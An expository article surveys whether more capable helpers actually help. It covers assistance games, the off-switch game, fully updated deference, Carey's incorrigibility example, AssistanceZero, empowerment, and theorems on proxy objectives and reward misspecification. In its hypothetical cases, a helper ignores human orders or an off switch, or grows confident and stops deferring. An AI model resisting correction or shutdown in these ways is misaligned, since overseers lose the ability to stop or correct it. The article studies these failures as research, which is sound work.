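# When a more capable helper has different goals: whether gains in capability become help

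## What does it mean for one agent's capability to help another?

A helper is an agent or tool that acts, advises or produces something on behalf of someone else, the beneficiary. Doctors, financial advisers, navigation apps, household robots and AI systems are all helpers. Economists study this relation as one between a principal and an agent, roboticists study it as human-robot collaboration, and AI researchers often study it as part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A question in all three fields is whether the beneficiary ends up better off when the helper gets much better at what it does.

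A person often benefits when her helper becomes more capable. For example, a doctor who diagnoses more accurately will usually cure more patients. But a helper's capability and its benefit to her are different measurements, and either can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse.

### Two measurements

Capability is how well the helper achieves whatever objective it has. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) quotes a similar definition of intelligence from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a narrower definition from philosophy, in which a machine-learning system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Neither definition mentions a second party,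 so a system could satisfy both without helping anyone.

Help is the improvement in the beneficiary's outcome, judged by her own goals, over what would have happened without the helper. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the cost of a task when a person works alone minus the cost when a robot joins in. In the paper's example, where cost is counted in steps, a cook needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone. With a robot that preheats the oven while she fetches the butter, the pair finish in six, so the robot's helpfulness is three steps, or a third of the original cost. If the robot instead boils water for spaghetti, its helpfulness is zero, however well it does this, because she is making a pie. The same action would have helped if she had wanted spaghetti. A clumsy robot that keeps dropping the flour scores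 below zero, however good its intentions. A robot that never burns the pie, working for someone who always does, scores infinity, because she would never succeed without it.

The subtraction requires choosing whose effort to count and what baseline to use. Freedman and colleagues point out that if only the human's effort counts, the formula favours a robot that does all the work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the utility of an AI system as the change in a person's ability to reach her goal because she used it. It allows the baseline to be either what she could do unaided at the same moment or what she could do before she first used the system. A student who writes better essays with a chatbot than without it gains by the first comparison, but she loses by the second if, a year later, her unaided essays are worse than they were before she started using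 it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj also collect 28 cases of systems that did well in tests but disappointed in use. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms on 18% of patients. These figures indicate poor capability outside the setting where its makers tested it, but they don't measure how much the software helped doctors. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the same cases doctors would have caught without it.

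Negative help is harm under the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states formally, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

We also need to specify who benefits, because the same tool can help one person and leave another worse off. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives a medical example with invented numbers, in which the AI raises the expected utility of health outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40. But the decision maker, who chooses whether to use the AI, is also worse off when an error comes to light that she would have avoided without it. Such errors subtract about 0.25 from her expected utility, which leaves it at 0.15, slightly below the 0.18 she would have had unaided.

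### Unlike goals, ignorance and unlike needs

To compare a helper's goals with a beneficiary's, we can represent each agent's goals with what decision theorists call a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holidays. If someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and only the order matters, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. To measure how strong her preferences are, we can find the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the end points are arbitrary, we can't compare her 0.75 with another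 person's without further assumptions. Help therefore has to be measured as a difference on the beneficiary's own scale, since subtracting the helper's score from the beneficiary's would give a meaningless number.

A helper has *unlike goals* when its utility function ranks some outcomes differently from the beneficiary's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the two parties separate utility functions, so the same act receives two scores. Its everyday example is a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. The two disagree about the fee but may agree about nearly everything else.

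Ignorance can look the same from outside. A friend orders the prawns for someone who hates prawns, wanting only that she enjoy her dinner. Telling him solves the problem. Telling the adviser that the fees are annoying does not, and an adviser who learns more about his client may simply learn which fees she is least likely to notice. So more knowledge cures ignorance of goals and can aggravate a conflict of goals, which is the main reason for keeping the two apart. (Assistance games, formal models in which the human's goals determine the helper's reward but the helper starts out not knowing them, deal with the friend's problem.)

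*Unlike needs* are different again. Here the beneficiary's circumstances or abilities differ from those the helper's makers had in mind, whether or not the helper means well. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this point about resources in general. Two people with identical bicycles do not have the same mobility if one of them has a physical impairment or never learned to ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) calls what separates them conversion factors, and sorts these into personal ones such as physical condition, social ones such as whether custom lets women cycle, and environmental ones such as decent roads. (Sen's own word "capability" refers to what the person is really able to do and be. In his vocabulary a bicycle has none.)

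Needs also vary within groups that look uniform to a designer. In *Accessibility for Whom?*, Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) showed 52 photographs of pavement obstacles to 190 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs, and asked which they felt confident of passing. Cane users judged more of the obstacles passable than scooter users did. The groups agreed fairly well about the mildest and worst obstacles but disagreed more about those in between. A missing kerb ramp troubled people on wheels much more than people with canes. A single "accessible" setting would therefore be wrong for many of the people who used it.

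### Four links between capability and help

For capability to become help, the helper must aim at something the beneficiary values, know enough about what she wants, and produce output in a form she can use. The beneficiary must then use that output.

Psychologists who study helping in children describe a similar chain. Dunfield (2014) argues in *A construct divided* that acting effectively for someone else requires recognising that the other person has a problem, working out its cause, and being motivated to do something about it. These conditions all concern the helper, but engineers who design assistants have also had to consider the person being helped. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) requires that a helpful robot lower the human's total cost and that the human be aware of the reduction, because otherwise she may carry on with her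 original plan. Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021) likewise hold in *Human-AI Symbiosis* that when an AI system complements a person, she has to recognise the help as well as receive it.

A gain in capability can strengthen any of these links, leave it as it was, or weaken it.

Getting better at pursuing an objective normally does not change the objective. A gain in capability can bring an agent's aim closer to what the beneficiary cares about if the earlier system could not represent what she cares about and the later one can. It can also make matters worse when the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants, and pursuing it harder makes the two diverge.

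Whether a more capable helper knows more about the beneficiary depends on what it has become better at. A system that understands ordinary speech better will misread fewer requests, but searching more deeply doesn't give a chess program any more information about its pupil. A less obvious danger comes from what Herrmann and colleagues call *reach*, the range of options and problems an agent has access to. They note that an agent with greater reach faces different decisions, as well as deciding better. The beneficiary will never have expressed a wish about some of those different decisions.

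Form can go either way for a plain reason. Some improvements make answers clearer, and others make them cleverer than the recipient can follow.

Uptake is the least predictable, since it covers what the beneficiary does in response. A better tool may attract users who ignored the old one, and it may change how much they find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) contains a theorem about someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather before acting. If some possible advice would make her final decision worse, then there is a path of steadily more informative advice along which the payoff from her decisions first falls and then rises. The proof starts with no advice, delivers the harmful advice with growing probability, and then gradually replaces it with the full truth. The harmful advice lowers the payoff by shifting the beliefs she uses to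 decide what else to look up. The theorem shows only that one such path exists when harmful advice is possible, but this is enough to rule out the assumption that more information from the helper always means better decisions.

### A route planner and a flight of stairs

In a constructed example, a woman who cannot climb stairs wants to walk to a clinic. She knows one route, which is level and takes 30 minutes. Her phone has a route planner whose only objective is to minimise walking time.

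The old version of the planner has a map that shows only streets. It proposes a level 20-minute route. She takes it and saves 10 minutes, so its help is +10.

The new version also covers footpaths and stairways, and it finds a 12-minute route that includes a flight of stairs. By the planner's objective this is a large improvement, from 20 minutes to 12, but the route is useless to her. If she notices the stairs on the screen, she follows the route she already knew, which takes 30 minutes, and the help is zero. If she discovers them three minutes into the walk and has to turn back, the trip takes 36 minutes and the help is −6.

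Now the designers add step-free access to the objective, so that both versions minimise walking time among routes without stairs. The old version still proposes its 20-minute route. The new one, with its better map, finds a level footpath that cuts the walk to 16 minutes.

| Objective | Version | Proposed route (capability: fewer minutes is better) | Her walk | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | Old | 20 min, level | 20 min | +10 |
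| Shortest time | New | 12 min, stairs | 30 min, or 36 if she has to turn back | 0, or −6 |
| Shortest time without stairs | Old | 20 min, level | 20 min | +10 |
| Shortest time without stairs | New | 16 min, level | 16 min | +14 |

Under the original objective, eight minutes of added capability reduced the help she received by at least ten minutes, while under the corrected objective, four minutes of added capability increased it by four minutes. The better map made the planner more capable in both cases, but it helped her only once the planner stopped using it to choose routes with stairs.

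The old planner deserves less credit than it seems to, because its objective ignored stairs as completely as the new one's did. It helped her because its map was too poor for it to find any stairs, so its limited capability protected her by accident.

The example also shows how different needs can turn into different goals. She ranks the level 20-minute route above the 12-minute route with stairs, and the planner ranks them the other way round. She too wants the quickest walk she can manage, but her knees change which route that is. In terms of the links, the planner's aim was roughly right, but it lacked a fact about her, so its output came in a form she could not use. After one wasted trip she might well delete the app, and then uptake would fail too.

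The results differ for a neighbour who climbs stairs easily and also knew only the 30-minute route. The new version saves him 18 minutes under the original objective and 14 under the step-free one. Requiring step-free routes for everybody would add four minutes to his trip without benefiting him, so a sensible planner asks each user whether they need one. The routing prototype that Li and colleagues built from their survey takes a similar approach, computing separate best paths for different groups.

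Real planners resemble the one in the example. Ünal, Eisenhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Shortest Isn't Safest* that most pedestrian navigation optimises distance or time and ignores stairs, uneven surfaces and places to rest. "Where's an alternative? There are stairs," one older interviewee told them. They built a planner that avoids such barriers and favours benches, toilets and shelters, then had 14 people with an average age of 80 walk one of its routes followed by a Google Maps route. Overall, the walkers preferred the senior-friendly route. The trial was small, everyone walked the routes in the same order, and the paired routes hardly differed in elevation, so it is better evidence about comfort and safety than about stairs. It also didn't test whether either planner helps in the strict sense, which would require a comparison with no planner.

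Public bodies sometimes do measure from the beneficiary's side. Transport for London's page *Step-free access* reports a 40% cut since 2016 in the additional journey time of people who need accessible routes, against a target of 50% by 2041. This measures the gap between travellers, which can grow even when the person with the longer journey is helped. With the old planner, the woman and her neighbour both walked for 20 minutes. With the new step-free option, she walks for 16 minutes, while he takes a route with stairs and walks for 12. The gap has grown from nothing to four minutes, even though she is better off by four minutes.

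### Two simple views

One simple view is that making a helper more capable eventually benefits everyone. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes a related view in AI research, that aligning an AI system is the same thing as improving its ability to carry out tasks. On this view, any failure to do what people want counts as a lack of skill.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that people constantly delegate to helpers whose goals differ from their own. Clients use advisers despite their fees, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the helper's competence benefits them more than the difference in goals harms them. The argument is a reply to an assumption they find implicit in much of the alignment literature, that we should let an AI choose the action only once its values match ours. This assumption is a milder form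 of the rival view that competence is worthless, or dangerous, to anyone who does not share the helper's goals.

The walk to the clinic shows that neither view holds in every case. Improving the planner left the woman worse off, which contradicts the spillover view. The old planner ranked routes differently from her and still saved her ten minutes, which contradicts the other view. Because the example is invented, it shows only that these outcomes are possible. Learning how often they happen, and under what conditions, requires measuring the beneficiary's outcome without the helper, with it, and again after the helper has improved.

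## How can a helper serve goals it does not know?

A helper with no aims of its own can still fail its beneficiary because it does not know what she wants. The friend who ordered the prawns was in this position. AI researchers study this problem with assistance games, a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Shared reward, private knowledge

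An assistance game has two players, a human and a helper. It is defined by the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given what both players do, and a reward function. The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) assigns a number to every combination of a state s, a human action a_H and a helper action a_R, and its parameter θ represents the human's goal. Before play begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In each round, both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Their aim is to maximize the expected total reward.

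Because the human and the helper share the same reward, the helper never gains by working against the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economics, where the agent is typically an employee with his own desires. In AI, they write, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". This is true in their model because they assume that the helper shares the human's goals and only lacks knowledge of them. If training has given a real system a different objective, it is not playing an assistance game, and theorems about assistance games do not apply to it.

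The helper's *belief* is a probability for each possible goal θ. After every human action, the helper updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted this way, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the helper can discard the rest of the history.

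The human benefits when the helper learns her goals, so she has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, a person shows a robot how to make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

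### A cook with two possible dishes

Suppose a cook is about to make either pie or spaghetti. Based on past evenings, her kitchen robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to pie and 0.6 to spaghetti. She then takes butter out of the fridge. People start this way 60% of the time when making pie and 20% of the time when making spaghetti. The robot updates by multiplying each probability by the matching rate, which gives 0.24 for pie and 0.12 for spaghetti. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become two thirds for pie and one third for spaghetti.

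The robot can preheat the oven or boil water. The right preparation saves her three steps, and the wrong one adds two because she has to undo it. Preheating has a ⅔ chance of being right, so it saves ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 2 = 1⅓ steps on average, while boiling water adds ⅓ of a step. The robot could also ask her which dish she is making. Answering takes her one step, after which the robot makes the right preparation, for a net saving of two. Or it could wait. Her next move will reveal the dish, but by then the right preparation will save only one step.

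So the robot should ask. If p is the probability it gives to pie, preheating is worth 5p − 2, which beats asking only when p is above 0.8, and here p is ⅔. If she is on the phone and cannot answer, the robot should preheat at once, because preheating is worth 1⅓ steps and waiting would save only one. If p were between 0.4 and 0.6, waiting would be better than either guess.

Sometimes one action is useful whichever goal turns out to be right. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a simulated home assistant, described in *NOPA*, that looks for such actions. In their illustration a person picks up two forks, and the robot infers that she is setting a table but cannot tell which of two tables. It fetches two plates and hands them to her. The method scores each possible subgoal by the time it would save multiplied by the probability that she will need it, and subtracts the helper's effort and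 any extra disturbance to the room. (The helper in *Smart Help* by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also infers what the person is able to do, so that it steps in only where she is stuck.)

### A goal that the designers left out

Now suppose the cook is making buttercream icing, which needs neither an oven nor boiling water. The robot's designers never thought of icing, so the robot gives it a prior probability of zero. After the butter, the robot assigns two thirds to pie and one third to spaghetti, as before. Icing stays at zero because updating multiplies its prior, and zero times any number is zero.

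Next she takes out icing sugar. Suppose 5% of people making pie do this at that point, to dust the crust, and 1% of people making spaghetti do. The robot's probability for pie rises to 91%, which is above 80%, so it preheats the oven without asking and she loses two steps. Any onlooker would have known from the sugar what she was making, but the robot became more certain that it was pie.

Greater capability doesn't fix this. The robot has already applied Bayes' rule correctly, and better planning would only get it to the oven sooner. Even saying "icing" would not help her if the robot treated the word as one more observation, because it would multiply that evidence by a prior probability of zero.

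A very small prior on icing would have been enough. Suppose icing starts at 1%, and pie and spaghetti share the other 99% in the old proportions. Suppose also that icing-makers reach for butter first as often as pie-makers do, that half of the icing-makers then take out icing sugar, and that fetching the mixer would save them three steps. After the same two observations, the robot assigns 74% to pie, 19% to icing and 7% to spaghetti. It asks, she answers, and it fetches the mixer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gives the general condition that the helper's estimate converges on the true goal if the prior gives that goal a probability above zero.

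Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that designers cannot ensure that a helper considers the right goal by giving every conceivable goal a little probability, because nobody can compute with all possible worlds and all possible values. Designers have to use shortcuts, and any shortcut may leave out the goal that matters.

### Why an uncertain helper accepts correction

Uncertainty about goals also gives a helper a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a helper that has a plan but does not know its value to the human, U. The helper can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch the helper off.

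Suppose U is either +10 or −10 and the helper gives +10 a probability of 0.6. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the helper waits and she knows what she wants, she permits the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The paper's theorem is that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the helper thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

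People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If she makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so it beats acting only when q is below 0.4. In this simple version, the helper should wait as long as it is more likely to be wrong than she is. A helper that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

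So deference fades as the helper learns. This does little harm if the helper has learned the truth, but if its prior excluded the truth, it will become confident and stop listening while it is still wrong. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pressed this objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference, against the Berkeley group that developed assistance games. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that means to tile the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could tell it the colour, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

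### Wrong priors and wrong models of people

Carey gives a numerical example of the objection. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the helper's reward function score the −50 as +54. A faulty helper then takes the risky action whatever the human says and however much it learns about her. The resulting −50 occurs 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to her average. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, the other 95% of cases cannot make up for this, and her expected value is negative whatever she does.

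An off switch changes nothing if the helper may ignore it. With a hard-wired switch, the person being helped can order the safe action and shut the helper down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average, but only while the helper cannot avoid the situation in which she can press the switch. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty.

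Milli and colleagues had already offered a partial remedy. In their simulations, a fallible human gives orders, and the helper infers her preferences from them and may disobey. With a correct model of her preferences, the helper does better than one that follows every order, and this advantage is eventually largest with the most error-prone humans. If the model lacks some features that she cares about, the helper disobeys too often and can do worse than if it simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features don't cause this problem, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose that the helper obey the first ten orders and check whether its model would have led it to follow them. If not, it keeps obeying. This test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

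Carey replies that the test relies on a sound model of the world. If the helper's model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, the helper will predict the human perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action forever. His example is contrived, but it shows that a check can catch only the errors that its assumptions allow it to detect.

The helper also needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people are far more complicated than the standard models, which treat them as optimal or as making mistakes in a simple random pattern. They work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the helper infers the wrong goals. Some errors in the model are harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that a helper using the maximum-likelihood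 estimate, the goal that best explains the orders so far, acts the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, though this does not hold for a full Bayesian helper. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve assistance games without assuming a rational human, which also reduced the computation exponentially.

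Another objection is that the model leaves out the difficulty of communicating goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an efficient solution might have the user transmit θ to the helper, after which both work on the task. Real people have no code for transmitting their goals, and the paper sets out to find efficient ways to communicate them.

### Building houses in Minecraft

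For years researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The goal is a blueprint of a house, which the human sees and the assistant does not. They work on the same plot, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and share a reward for each block that brings the plot closer to the blueprint.

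The first experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries actions and reinforces those that lead to more reward. An agent trained this way and shown the blueprint finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while human players took about ten minutes to get that far. An assistant trained with the same algorithm but without the blueprint built essentially nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. The reward was also noisy, because it depended on what the human did and even sensible guesses often turned out wrong. After considerable tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house.

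AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. Such a search requires the outcome and reward of each move, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. So the network learns to predict which block the human wants at each place in the grid and what she will do next. The search then uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Turning off the search after training did not change the results, which suggests that the gain came from what the network had learned.

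The assistant's performance also depended on the simulated human it trained with. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted real players badly. Those trained to imitate recorded players predicted well but built too slowly. The best assistants trained with a simulated human that combined imitation and planning, which was based on only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

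Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way companies begin training chatbots. That assistant first learned to predict what human builders do, and then to imitate an expert helper. Real players also built the same house alone and with each of several assistants, and rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating from real players |
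|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it responded to correction. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the rest of the extra blocks.

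This is good evidence that inferring a hidden goal can turn skill at building into help, at least where goals have a regular structure. The network could represent every possible blueprint, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the true goal is missing from those the helper can represent. It also did not include a chatbot's full training with human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building an assistance game for language models, with chat messages as actions, a second model playing the user, and a third judging whether the task got done.

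### Learning a shared code

Two papers from 2026 deal with how human and helper come to understand each other.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who start without a common language. In each round the human has a current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The paper's algorithms guarantee that average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the two begin with a shared table linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Leaving constants aside, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth in the first case and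 a hundredth in the second. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

These guarantees require the human to cooperate closely. She must follow her half of the algorithm, changing her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Few users of a real assistant would meet the first condition, and a persuasive assistant could easily violate the second.

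*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a helper can go wrong even when the true goal is among those it considers. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone building A had to do this, while someone building B could equally have started with the top, so a literal-minded robot gives the move a likelihood of 1 under A and ½ under B. If its prior probability for A was b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b).

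When b is 0.2 this comes to one third, so the robot still expects B and puts the last block on top. For any b below one third, a person who wants A has no move that stops the robot from building B. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the likelihoods already describe someone who never makes a mistake.

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the person chose her move so that it would understand her. If she had wanted B and known how the literal robot reasoned, she would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. A block at the side therefore shows that she wants A, and the robot's probability for A rises to 1 from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. They reach this understanding in one round, and computing it takes little time.

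The proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside for the human, and she is nearly perfectly rational. A person who wants B but isn't thinking about signals might still put her block at the side, and the robot would then misread her. Earlier researchers worried about this sensitivity. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot at least gives the human a way to steer it, which the literal robot may not. Neither robot can learn a goal to which it initially gives a probability of exactly zero.

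### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to increase the person's *empowerment* without inferring her goals. Empowerment is how much her choice of actions can determine what happens, measured as the largest possible mutual information between her next T actions and the state she ends up in. If the outcome of every action is certain, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so someone who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment and someone who can reach two has 1.

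Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained helpers on this measure in *AvE*. They give the example of a robot that controls several doors. Opening all of them is no better than opening the two useful ones, because one of the others is too small for the person and another leads to a place she can already reach.

They then simulated a person surrounded by four blocks that only the helper could move. A helper that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always got her there, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, she arrived in only 55% of trials. In the failures, the helper had pushed a block onto her actual destination, and she stood beside it with no way to correct the mistake. She arrived in 50% of trials when the helper treated every square as a possible goal, so a longer list does not always help, though Milli and colleagues' simulations might suggest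 it does. The empowerment helper succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues also tested an approximation that needed less computation with real people landing a simulated spacecraft. The helper learned to steady the craft, and more landings succeeded.

Song and colleagues (2025) have since used empowerment to measure how much power language-model agents have, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). This is different from training an assistant to increase a user's power.

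Giving a person more options does not always help her. Someone who has just laid the table gains nothing from a robot that clears it so that she could lay it differently. Puig and colleagues expect that in realistic homes a helper with no knowledge of people's goals would often get in their way, which is one reason their assistant moves from general to specific help as its confidence grows.

Empowering one person can disempower another. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which leaves colleagues less able to arrange their own work. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds, trained the assistant to benefit the user, and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost empowerment in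 27% to 96% of the worlds. They also prove that the bystander must lose empowerment whenever the assistant takes actions that help the user but disempower the bystander often enough to outweigh anything the bystander gains elsewhere.

More capable assistants did not always do more of this damage. The harm depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even in worlds with identical layouts. That objective could also include the bystander's empowerment, but someone would have to decide how much help the user should give up for other people's sake.

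## What happens when a more capable helper pursues the wrong target?

Unlike the helper in an assistance game, most working systems pursue a fixed proxy objective, such as minutes of walking, clicks or tests passed. The route planner that ignored stairs had such an objective, and a better map made it less useful to the woman who relied on it. Researchers have worked out when greater capability must make a system less useful, and have looked for this effect in trained systems.

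### Water and fertiliser

In a hypothetical example, a farmer has a budget of 10 to divide between water and fertiliser. Her harvest equals her spending on water multiplied by her spending on fertiliser, so neither is any use without the other. She currently spends 1 on water and 4 on fertiliser, leaves 5 unspent, and harvests 4. She then hands the budget to a helper whose only goal is to get more water onto the field. A more capable helper finds more ways to spend money on water.

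| Water (a) | Fertiliser (b) | Harvest (a × b) | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no helper) | 4 | 4 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | +20 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | +12 |
| 9.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 | −1.1 |

Until water reaches 6, the helper pays for it with idle money, and each unit adds 4 to the harvest. After that, every additional unit takes money from the fertiliser budget. The harvest drops below its original level once water passes about 9.6. The helper does better by its own objective in every row, and a farmer who had seen only the first three rows would have good reason to want a more capable helper.

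### When an incomplete objective must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. The helper's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. Resources limit how much of everything can exist at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. The helper keeps improving its objective as far as these limits allow.

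If the helper settles in a final state, every attribute that its objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the helper could reduce it a little more to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good for the person is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually drives her utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level of utility, a helper could pursue some incomplete objective to its limit while her utility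 keeps returning to at least that level.

Changing the farm example shows what each condition does. Suppose the harvest were a + b. Moving money from fertiliser to water would then not reduce the harvest, so it would rise from 5 to 10 and stay there. This version fails the compactness condition because the two inputs can replace each other without limit. With a × b, each swap reduces the harvest by more as fertiliser gets scarcer.

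The floor matters too. If a contract obliges the helper to spend at least 1 on fertiliser, the harvest ends at 9, more than double where it began. (A harvest can't fall below zero, so the farm illustrates the mechanism but not the full theorem, which needs a utility with no lowest value.)

The outcome also depends on slack in the budget. With a budget of 20, the helper raises water to 9.7 without touching the fertiliser, and the harvest is 38.8. The farmer gains almost 35 from the same helper that previously left her 1.1 worse off. The theorem concerns a helper that optimises indefinitely, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular helper has already passed the peak.

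Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so these four attributes compete. Whichever two attributes the designers put in the objective, the system ends up doing more harm than good.

### Bigger networks in simulated traffic

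Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same pattern in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They wrote nine faulty objectives for four simulators, covering road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a faulty objective and also scored it on the true one. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, and as a check also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

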